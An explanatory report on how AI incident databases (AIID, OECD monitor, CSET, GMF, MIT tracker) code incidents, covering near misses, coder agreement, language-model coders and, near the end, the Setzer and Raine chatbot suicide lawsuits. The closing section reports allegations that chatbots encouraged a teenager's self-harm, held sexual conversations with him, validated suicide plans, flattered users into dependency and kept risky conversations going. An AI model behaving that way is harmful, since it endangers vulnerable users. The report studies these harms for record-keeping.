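# Adapting AI incident coding schemes to generative AI, autonomous agents and frontier models

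## How AI incidents are recorded and coded

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an artificial intelligence system harmed people, property or the environment, or came close to doing so. Its editors work mainly from news stories, court filings and company statements, because outsiders can seldom examine the system itself. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, groups such reports into numbered incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM). A third repository, AIAAIC, covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Aviation and computer security have long kept comparable records so that people can look up past failures and have a better chance of preventing new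 ones.

News stories alone are hard to count or compare, so coders describe each incident with a coding scheme, a set of fields, permitted values and decision rules (the databases usually call it a taxonomy). A field might hold the type of harm, the number of people injured, or how independently the system acted. Researchers designed the older schemes mainly for classifiers, robots and self-driving cars, whose harms can usually be tied to a date, a place and a product. Harm from a chatbot, an image generator or an AI agent (a system that uses tools to act toward a goal, with some independence between human inputs) often lacks one of these, so editors have to stretch an old field or add a new one.

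### From news report to record

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a nearby suburb, for stealing five watches, worth an estimated $3,800, from a Shinola store. He had nothing to do with the theft. According to NPR's *'The Computer Got It Wrong'* (2020), detectives had zoomed in on grainy security footage and run the suspect's image through facial recognition software, which matched it to Williams. Police held him for nearly 30 hours (Torres, 2020, *Black man wrongfully arrested because of incorrect facial recognition*).

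*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out how the AIID currently turns such a story into a record. An editor first enters the story as a report, with its author, date and text, and searches for an existing record of the same event. If there is none, the editor opens a new incident and writes a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and entries for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Later stories about the same event go into the same record. The Williams record, *Incident 74*, holds 11 reports, including a 2021 story on Williams's lawsuit and a 2024 story on the settlement.

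Before any of this, the editor has to decide whether the AI made a difference to the harm. Atherton and McGregor propose a but-for test, in which the editor judges whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The answer is easy in this case because the software supplied the name. But the editor bases that answer on journalism and legal allegations, and the AIID does not rule on whether they are true.

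Even an incident's date can be wrong. Editors should enter the day of the harmful event, or a filing or publication date if they cannot establish that day. Torres, citing the complaint against the police, gives January 9 as the date of the call that summoned Williams, but the AIID record has January 30. A passage that coders attached to the record puts the call on "a Thursday afternoon in January". Both dates were Thursdays, so a coder with only that passage could not have caught the discrepancy. The three-week difference hardly affects a count of incidents per year, but it would matter to anyone matching the arrest to a software version or a police log.

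The record lists DataWorks Plus as the developer and the Detroit Police Department as the deployer. It omits the Michigan State Police, which owned the software, according to the ACLU's *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*. The AIID counts anyone who authorized or implemented a system as a deployer, so that agency arguably belongs in the record too.

The AIID also hosts separate schemes that add further codes, including the CSET taxonomy, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made for the database. A coder using the taxonomy's first edition gave the Detroit software a "High" level of autonomy, the value for a system that acts with no human involvement. But detectives chose the image, ran the search and acted on the hit, so "Low", the value for output that a person weighs before acting, fits far better. The coder may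 have been thinking only of the matching step, which the software performs alone. The definition allows that reading because it does not specify which action counts.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker (MIT tracker), which codes AIID incidents with a language model, filed the case under unequal performance across groups, but one false match cannot establish that. Another report in the record, citing Detroit police statistics, found that the department had used the technology almost exclusively on Black people so far that year. This is evidence of unequal use, but it doesn't show how accurate the software is. The instructions for the second CSET edition, in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, are stricter in that coders should mark discrimination only on clear evidence and never on expectation alone. Two coders could read the same 11 reports and reasonably code the case differently.

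Software does nearly all of this work at the OECD. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily pipeline that starts from clusters of news articles. One language model discards unrelated events, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event receives the most common label. Another model writes the summary and fills in fields such as harm type and severity from three articles. The OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) was produced this way for a later case, in which a woman sued the Detroit police over a false match. The generated rationale labels the case an incident because "malfunction or misuse" of the system led to emotional distress and a violation of rights. It includes the police's denial of this and cites the lawsuit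 and the pattern of similar cases as support. The pattern is a fair reason for suspicion but weak evidence about this particular arrest, and "malfunction or misuse" doesn't specify which of the two caused the harm.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. Near harm requires that the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and that something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count this as near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. Potential harm without such an event is classed separately as an AI issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022)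 called the AIID's incident definition "eventy" and explained that reports of risks with no harm event had piled up in the review queue.

The OECD draws the line at harm that has actually happened. In the definition set out by Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

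- injury or damage to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Perset and Aranda place near misses there explicitly.

A case from *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) shows the difference. A self-driving car runs a red light because the angle of the sun keeps it from detecting the signal. The CSET labels below come from that paper, and the others follow from the AIID and OECD definitions.

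| What happens next | CSET taxonomy | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits and injures a pedestrian | Harm event | Incident | Incident |
| The pedestrian jumps clear at the last second | Near miss | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| The intersection is empty | Harm issue, not imminent | Issue, most likely | Hazard |

The near misses in the middle row make totals from the two databases hard to compare, because the AIID counts them as incidents and the OECD counts them as hazards. Adding OECD hazards to OECD incidents does not fix this, since hazards also include risks that never came near to hurting anyone. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to harmonize the AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards, but the two databases would still classify near misses differently unless one organization moved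 them. AIAAIC also includes events that only potentially cause harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), and legislators have written narrower definitions.

### The CSET taxonomy

Hoffmann and Frase built the second edition of the CSET taxonomy after a year in which annotators worked through about 100 AIID incidents. Their framework requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity that suffers, a harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between that system's behavior and the harm. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall after staff failed to set its brakes following a maintenance check. The train used AI, but this was not an AI harm because the AI played no part in the crash. The direct link was present when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its model had been slow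 to recognize the person.

The taxonomy then separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm, such as injury, financial loss or damage to property, is material and a third party can verify it. Intangible harm, such as discrimination or a violation of rights, usually cannot be observed directly. For tangible harm only, Hoffmann and Frase also distinguish harm that occurred from harm that may occur, and classify near misses separately as imminent potential harm. They did not extend these distinctions to intangible harm because they found that news reports rarely contain enough detail to tell an intangible harm from the mere risk of one.

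Their annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more about intangible harms. In one difficult case, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the match. Some people would call that a disappointment, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which would count as harm.

The Williams arrest passes the four-element test. Williams suffered no reported injury or property damage, and lost pay would count only if a source documented it. That leaves a violation of civil rights, which is an intangible harm. Thirty hours in a cell are easy to observe and verify, but none of the tangible categories covers them. Anyone who filters the data for tangible harm because they consider it more reliable will lose cases like this one.

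### Goals, Methods and Failures

The CSET taxonomy mainly records what harm took place. A second scheme, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), covers why the system failed. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor had coders record what the system was for, what technology it used, and which technical faults led to the harm. Coders mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if it is an inference but more than a bare possibility.

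In the worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated the Arabic for "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal, translation, is clear from the news reports. The coder then looks up which methods systems with the same goal used in earlier incidents, and combines this with expert knowledge and any technical details in the press. One report mentioned Facebook's move to neural machine translation, which supports the label "neural network". The failure causes, distributional bias and limited training data, were assigned from what specialists know about translating a language with many dialects, without anyone having inspected the model.

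Marking guesses as "potential" was a good decision, because they made up 51% of the labels in the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor reported. Coders assigned an average of 1.2 goals and 3.8 failure causes per incident, so the part of the scheme with the least evidence received the most labels. Some incidents do have several causes, but earlier codes also inform later ones, so a mistaken guess about one translation system can spread to the next. A count of "distributional bias" across the database therefore partly reflects what experts expected to find, unless the analyst keeps only the known labels.

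GMF also presupposes that something technical went wrong. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge the tension with the AIID's wider scope, which includes cases where the AI worked as designed and a person used it to do harm.

### What the fields take for granted

Both schemes work best when an identifiable victim is harmed on a known date by one system, sold as a single product that is responsible for the harm. The second CSET edition has fields for the year, month and day, and coders may estimate the first two. It also includes a question on whether the AI was interacting with another AI, with a note that this "happens very rarely". For tangible harm, it requires a specific victim who is identifiable in principle. For intangible harm, its designers relaxed this rule to accept a group that coders can characterize, such as the users of a website.

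The editors knew that real cases can fit these assumptions poorly, as some did even before generative AI. Paeth and colleagues point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the process, when the harm ended, or whether this was one incident or one per family. They also note that a language model with millions of users can repeat a rare error thousands of times. The AIID introduced the "variant" for distinct events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms, so that editors can group them with that incident. Variants help with repetition, but editors still need to be able to tell which system was involved.

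That is harder with generative AI, because several parties are usually involved in one product. For a tool that drafts legal briefs, a model developer trained the underlying model, an application builder turned it into the drafting tool, a law firm (the deployer) adopted the tool, and one of the firm's lawyers (the user) typed the request. One company may fill several of these roles. The product also includes a scaffold, the code that gives the model instructions, connects it to tools such as a case-law search, and carries out its actions.

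Suppose a court receives a brief that cites a case that does not exist. The model may have invented the case. The scaffold may have skipped the search or passed along the wrong result. The firm may have dropped its usual review, and the lawyer may not have read the draft. The AIID records these actors in two fields. The developer field covers whoever built, trained or supplied the technology, which includes both the model developer and the application builder. The deployer field covers whoever selected, operated or intentionally used the system, which includes both the firm and the lawyer. Editors can enter several names in each field, but the fields do not show who did what. The product goes under implicated systems, and the scaffold has no field of its own.

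Incident reports also often omit the names of the AI tool and its developer. When a court filing does not identify the tool, Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to infer the developer from how common its tools are in the market. Even access to one company's files might not establish the cause of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs of an incident can be scattered among cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that use a model's output, and that no single party sees them all.

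### Measuring agreement between coders

Because so many fields call for judgment, database users need to know the inter-rater reliability, or how consistently different coders choose the same value. For the second CSET edition, two annotators classified every incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed the results. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it.

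The simplest measure is the share of incidents on which two coders agree, but that figure flatters any field where nearly everyone answers "no". Cohen's kappa, named for the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

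Suppose two coders each read 100 incidents and record whether each incident involved a minor. They agree on 90 of them, and each coder answers "no" 90 times. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would say "no" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases and "yes" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

The raw counts explain the drop. Both coders said "no" to 85 incidents and "yes" to 5, and they split on the other 10. Each coder would report 10 incidents involving minors, but of the 15 incidents that at least one coder flagged, both flagged only 5. A researcher studying the individual cases would therefore get a substantially different set from each coder.

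The problem gets worse with rarer categories. If two coders each say "yes" to one incident in 100, and they pick different ones, they agree 98% of the time but kappa is slightly below zero. Incident databases have many such categories, including some that people most want to count correctly, such as deaths.

Kappa depends on how common the category is. The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8 if each coder answered "yes" half the time. Comparing kappas between a common field and a rare one can therefore mislead, so it is better to publish the underlying counts too. A high kappa also does not mean the codes are correct. Two coders who both took Williams's arrest date from the AIID record would agree perfectly on January 30, which is the wrong date.

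## How the existing schemes were revised for generative AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, CSET had recently begun work on the second edition of its taxonomy, and Pittaras and McGregor were about to publish GMF. The OECD's monitor and the MIT tracker came later. CSET and GMF coders gained most of their experience on incidents involving older technology. CSET has since stopped coding incidents, while GMF now has a few labels that suit language models. The OECD and the MIT tracker's team use language models as coders, so they can recode old incidents much more easily when a scheme changes.

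### CSET's second edition

In the first edition, CSET's coders rated the overall severity of each of the roughly 100 incidents. The severity definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* mix harm that happened with harm that almost happened. "Moderate", for instance, covers both injuries and near-injuries, so a crash and a narrow escape could receive the same rating. Coders also recorded in a separate field whether each event was a near miss, but they answered "unclear" for 44 incidents and found that harm had occurred in 41.

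The second edition separates actual harm from near misses but does not rate overall severity. CSET left severity and the spread of harm to future versions of its framework. Coders also apply the four-element test for AI harm, which excludes many events that the AIID accepts as incidents. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of 16 law enforcement incidents pass the test, compared with 19 of 35 in arts, entertainment and recreation and 6 of 15 in education. Counting only AI harms as CSET defines them therefore gives policing a larger share of incidents, and entertainment a smaller one, than in the AIID as a whole.

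New yes-or-no questions cover the setting of the incident. Four concern tests and demonstrations, and ask whether developers or users ran the test and whether conditions were controlled or realistic. These questions have become more useful with generative AI, because researchers can get a chatbot to produce dangerous advice without anyone acting on it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and 3 of the 12 matches for 2025 were safety tests. Another question asks whether the incident occurred in a domain with physical objects, since injury is more likely there. That is a good guide for cars and robots but a poor one for chatbots, which may contribute to a death through conversation alone.

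CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work, according to the README in its GitHub repository for the taxonomy (CSET, 2023). Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET codes on the AIID, so some annotations may not have reached the public site by then. Even 300 is less than a fifth of the 1,600 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?*. CSET also did not choose its incidents at random, as Hoffmann (2025) acknowledges in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, so the proportions in its data do not describe the database as a whole.

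Hoffmann's report comes closest to a further revision. Hoffmann used the annotated incidents to derive six ways in which AI leads to harm, then sorted 200 randomly chosen AIID incidents to check that the six still fit newer cases. Three are intentional: systems designed to harm, misuse of ordinary systems, and attacks on AI systems. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", where deploying a system in a particular context causes unintended damage. These categories suit generative AI better than a list of technical faults does, but the AIID has not added them to the schemes it hosts.

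### New labels in GMF

Pittaras and McGregor gave GMF no fixed list of labels, so it does not need new editions. A coder who meets an unfamiliar technology or failure can create a label with a short definition, and later coders can reuse it. They reported that coding an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the coder also had to write labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable ones already existed.

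The current lists include several labels that suit language models. In the AI Incident Database's *GMF*, 18 incidents have "chatbot" as a known goal, and 36 have "misinformation generation hazard" as a known failure. "Code generation" and "voice generation" each appear once, as potential goals. Some of these labels may be original, since chatbots are much older than ChatGPT. "Transformer", the type of neural network behind most language models, was already an example in the original paper. The database lists Pittaras as GMF's maintainer and McGregor as a contributor, so they are the most likely people to have added any later labels, but the listing has no change history to confirm this.

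There is less evidence that GMF was extended to image generators. Its most common known technologies are visual object detection, with 74 incidents, and image segmentation, with 50, both of which are used to analyze images. None of its most common labels refers to image generators or to the diffusion models that many of them use.

GMF fits poorly with incidents that involve no technical failure, and better labels would not solve this. Paeth and colleagues cite deepfakes from Turkey's 2023 presidential election and conclude that coders need not apply GMF to such cases. This is sensible, but it leaves a large gap. Malicious use is the largest of seven domains in the codes that the AIID hosts from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog of AI risks, with 283 of 988 incidents (AI Incident Database, *MIT*).

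### The OECD's switch to language models

According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, the OECD monitor began its first phase in 2023 and used traditional machine learning to sort the news until November 2024. Since then the OECD has used OpenAI's language models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o for sorting and o3-mini for the fields. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, so the OECD must have changed at least one model since the switch. The OECD is recoding older records with the new method for consistency and has added "Hazards" to the monitor's name.

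Each record has fields including country, industry, harm type, severity, affected stakeholders and the AI system's task. The OECD modeled the monitor's original filters on its framework for classifying AI systems, which helps users compare incidents with other OECD work. But standard values can fit new cases badly. For example, one OECD record concerns a warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks. It lists consumers and businesses as the affected stakeholders and economic or property harm as the harm type, but gives the system's task only as "Other". According to the generated rationale, the warning is a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. No specific event had occurred either, so a count of hazards partly measures how often journalists write about a risk.

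The same rationale rules out a category called "Complementary Information", which covers updates on past incidents. The OECD's published method has only incidents, hazards and unrelated events, which suggests the labels have changed again since the OECD wrote it.

Some of the rules may also work poorly for harms that come to light slowly. The pipeline adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company months after a death, the lawsuit could create a second record, although a later step compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones and may catch the duplicate. The voting rule can also hide harm, because the pipeline labels an event a hazard if two of three articles discuss it as a risk, even when the third reports an injury.

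In 2025 the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it uses the OECD's existing definition of an incident and is meant to serve as a benchmark across countries and sectors. The monitor already takes some of its fields from the framework, and the OECD is developing a way for people to submit reports in the same format. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These could supply details that news stories leave out, which may help more than adding more fields.

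The OECD has also looked for new kinds of harm without changing the fields. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the monitor's records into 14 themes, including synthetic media and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. This reveals new topics early, but a theme's share can fall just because another story gets more attention.

### The MIT tracker's design

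The MIT tracker classifies AIID reports by making two requests to a language model. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the process as it worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first request, the model summarizes the incident, identifies the reported harms and assigns codes for the risk and its cause. In the second, it rates the severity of each harm from that structured information alone. Mylius excluded the original reports from the second request because their commentary had contributed to misclassifications. But if the model misses a harm in the first request, it cannot go back to the reports in the second. The model also writes a short justification for every code, so a reader can trace a mistake.

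Mylius took ten types of harm from the CSET taxonomy. Five cover injury to people, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The rest cover privacy violations, unequal treatment, toxic content, breaches of human or civil rights, and harm to democratic norms.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker originally scored severity from 0 to 10. In June 2025 the team cut this to five levels, tried to remove ambiguities from the definitions and reclassified every incident (AI Incident Tracker, 2025). The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now has thirteen categories, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The additions are psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to work out what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The team probably added them after June 2026, when a pilot study still used ten categories.

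All three matter for chatbots and image generators, though psychological harm partly revives a category from CSET's first edition, which coders applied to 18 incidents. In 2025, editors at the AI Incident Database began tracking epistemic harm through their lists of entities, which avoids a new scheme but gives users no severity rating.

The tracker rates single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. Its "negligible" rating also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so users can't tell from the ratings how often AI caused small financial losses.

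### How far the tracker agrees with experts

Mylius's early spot-checks suggested that the severity ratings for around 20% of incidents differed from a human's by 1 or 2 points, and that some differed by much more. These checks predate the five-level scale, so the figure does not apply to the current ratings.

The team then ran a more systematic pilot, which it published in the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded 10 incidents, using the same instructions as the model, then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus codes. The team tested eight language models against these codes.

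For severity, the team used quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for values with an order. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so a gap of three levels costs nine times as much as a gap of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

The two experts' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The table compares the experts' agreement with each other to the models' agreement with the consensus, before any changes to the instructions.

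| Codes | Ratings per coder | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 (ten per incident) | Several matched or beat the experts |
| EU AI Act risk level | 10 | Much worse, with four models below chance |
| Cause | 30 (three per incident) | All eight beat the experts |
| Risk domain | 10 | Most were close to the experts |
| Risk subdomain | 10 | Leading models fell just short |

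The severity result is less impressive than it looks, because a kappa of 0.31 is a low bar. Kappa may overstate the experts' disagreement, since it tends to be low when one value dominates. Few incidents cause ten types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably "negligible". But when experts agree this little, it is unclear which ratings are right.

The comparison also favors the models somewhat. The experts' figure measures agreement between two people coding separately, while each model's figure measures its agreement with the codes those two people had discussed and corrected. A careful coder may agree more often with corrected codes than with another person's first attempt. A third expert's score, based on coding alone and measured against the same consensus, would be a fairer benchmark.

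To improve the EU AI Act codes, the team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the models' mistakes and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts on every set of codes. But this test used the same 10 incidents, so the new instructions may partly reflect details specific to those cases. Each incident also accounts for 10 percentage points of the exact-match score. The team acknowledges that the sample is small and plans to hold back some human-coded incidents for later checks.

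When the team ran each model repeatedly on the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same code 94% of the time, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Consistent codes can still be wrong, but consistency matters for tracking trends because rerunning an inconsistent model could change the totals even if the incidents stayed the same.

For now, the tracker's severity ratings are useful for finding cases to read, but much less useful for supporting claims about small changes from year to year. The pilot tested only the ten original harm types, so it provides no evidence about the three added ones. The team plans a larger study, and the tracker's website still lists an article on the tracker's agreement with experts as forthcoming.

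### Keeping categories current and comparable

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the central difficulty with revision is that a list of technologies from before the transformer would now put most incidents under "other", but constantly changing the list makes it hard to compare years.

GMF's open tags reduce the need for an "other" code but can distort trends. If a coder creates the label "code generation" in 2025, earlier incidents will lack it until someone recodes them, so a chart of the label would show a rise partly because the coders' vocabulary changed. Broad categories need revising less often but obscure more differences between incidents. In the MIT codes on the AIID, the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness" contains 253 of the 261 incidents in its domain. A car that misses a pedestrian and a coding assistant that writes faulty software could both belong there. Even the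 MIT list has changed, from 23 subdomains in Mylius's account to 24 in the 2026 pilot.

Comparability matters because incident databases capture only a fraction of harms. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can still be informative if the bias in the data stays stable. Suppose real cases rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and a database captures 10% of them each year. Its count rises from 100 to 150, which matches the real increase of 50%. If editors instead broaden the category in the second year and capture 20%, the count rises from 100 to 300, and the harm appears to have tripled.

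Recoding the old incidents fixes much of this, and both the OECD and the MIT team do it. One person could also do it without a language model, recoding 1,600 incidents in 80 to 133 hours at GMF's rate of 3 to 5 minutes each, provided the labels already existed. But recoding can't recover facts that the original stories left out. A news report from 2016 may omit which model a company used, and a new field for that would stay empty. Recoding also changes figures that people may have cited, so a database should keep the old codes alongside the new ones. Coding a sample of incidents under both versions would show how much of any jump came from the revision.

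### One scheme or several

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has never chosen a single scheme because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Its *List of taxonomies* includes the second CSET edition, GMF and the MIT codes, and makes contributors responsible for their own schemes. A lawyer studying the Williams arrest can use CSET's codes for the rights violation, while an engineer can use GMF's for the failed face match. New schemes can also be added without changing the old ones.

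The weakness of this arrangement is upkeep. New incidents stopped receiving CSET codes when CSET stopped annotating. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the hosted schemes to the whole database. The MIT tracker comes closest to full coverage, on its own website. Combining schemes makes the gaps worse. When the AIID had about 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET codes and 188 with GMF codes. If the two teams had chosen incidents independently, only about 54 would have both sets of codes. The real overlap may be larger, because GMF's coders began with the first 12% of the database and CSET's may have favored older cases too.

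The OECD argues for consistent reporting across borders so that companies and governments can learn from incidents elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues say there is still no agreed way to analyze incident data or compare it over time, and they want common approaches in place before national rules become fixed. Incompatible definitions also make it harder for a company that operates in several countries to know which events it must report.

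Sidhu and colleagues reasonably argue that definitions of an incident need to converge because they determine legal duties, but that schemes can differ because people use them to answer different questions. Still, a shared definition would not make the AIID's data much easier to use if each scheme covers a different fraction of it. A small set of common fields applied to every incident, with specialist schemes on top, would probably serve most users better than a single detailed standard or the current mix of schemes.

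Mengesha and colleagues also show how researchers can find relevant incidents without a predefined category. They write a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period. A language model then searches the original reports for matches. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, the model found two matching AIID incidents in 2024, with one case each. It found 12 in 2025, which covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of these came from three records that combined many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

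## Coding psychological harm and dependency after chatbot users' deaths

A death is one of the easiest harms to record, but a chatbot's contribution to a suicide is much harder to code because the relevant events took place over months of private conversation, and the public usually learns about them from a lawsuit. In two American cases, one settled and one still in court, coders have to rely heavily on the families' allegations.

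### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, in April 2023. He grew attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide on February 28, 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 826*, she alleges that his mental health "quickly and severely declined" once he started using the app, that chatbots began sexual conversations with him and encouraged him to take his own life, and that the company lacked safeguards for vulnerable users.

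After the lawsuit, Character.AI announced new safety features, including improved detection and response, but this was not an admission. In May 2025 a judge allowed the case to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI disclosed a mediated settlement with the family, which resolves the lawsuit without a finding on what the chatbot contributed.

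An automated coder can easily miss this distinction. The generated rationale in the OECD's *AI Chatbot Incident Spurs Calls for App Store Accountability* (2025) wrongly describes the May ruling as one that "confirms the AI system's role in the harm".

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August. The defendants in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) are several OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and unnamed employees and investors. The seven claims include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. In the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the family's lawyers allege that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted Adam's suicide plans. According to Fortune (2025), the family also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations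 were but did not end them.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was reviewing the filing and offered the family its sympathy. On the day of the lawsuit, it also published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including content blocking and users' access to emergency services (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with eleven other lawsuits and paused them until a coordinating judge took over. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) concerns only how courts will manage the cases. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI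 Over Deaths*, published the same day, describes families who don't yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from strict product liability. The National Law Review contrasts two earlier rulings on social media, both from 2023. A California decision treated Facebook as more like a service, while a federal decision examined individual features separately. The official title of the OpenAI cases, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", does not settle the question. The plaintiffs' lawyers had titled their petition "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", so a coder who took the type of harm from the title would have coded the same cases differently depending on which document they used.

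### Physical harm, psychological harm or both

The Setzer case belongs under both physical and psychological harm. His death is an undisputed physical harm. His decline and attachment over the previous ten months are psychological harms, and the public evidence for them comes mostly from his mother's lawsuit. A coder should enter the two kinds of harm separately, with a note on the evidence for each. If the coder enters only the death, the record omits the harms that someone might have noticed in time to intervene. A user who went through the same decline and survived would also appear to belong to a different type of incident.

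The OECD's definition of an incident puts mental health in the same category as physical injury, so it cannot separate the two by itself. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* can, because it rates psychological harm on a separate scale and allows several harms per incident. Its counts therefore overlap, and adding the physical and psychological totals could count one person twice.

On the AIID's own site, Incident 826 has only machine-assigned MIT risk codes, which place it under "overreliance and unsafe use", within human-computer interaction. The codes describe the risk fairly, but none shows that a person died. Anyone using these codes to find deaths would also have to read the incident descriptions.

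Dependency is hard to code because it can be a harm or lead to one. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may be no worse off for it. It would be better to record dependency in its own field and add a psychological harm only when a source describes a loss, such as withdrawal from friends or distress when access ends. Such evidence exists in Setzer's case, though it is contested. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the OpenAI cases blame dependency on particular features, including persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. Coders could record this claim in a field for implicated features without taking a position on whether ChatGPT is legally a product.

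### The incident date

The AIID dates the incident to February 28, 2024, the day Setzer died, following its rule of using the day of the harmful event. That date suits a count of deaths, but he used the app for most of 2023, and his mother says his decline began that year too. A researcher comparing psychological harm with changes to the app in 2023 would miss this case when searching by date.

The editor's notes solve part of the problem with a timeline from first use to the settlement, but software can't easily sort or count free text. Separate fields for first use, first reported harm, the most serious event and the first public report would work better. A coder could fill in all four here, although the date of first reported harm would rest on an allegation. These fields matter even more for users who survive, since a gradual decline may have no single day that stands out.

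The OECD's monitor dates records by news coverage. At least five of its records appear to cover Setzer's death, with dates from November 2024 to March 2026. *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025) combines his death with that of a ChatGPT user and takes its date from the parents' testimony. The monitor therefore counts one death several times and two deaths as one incident. These errors may not cancel out, because the number of records depends on how often a family appears in the news.

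### What the chatbot did

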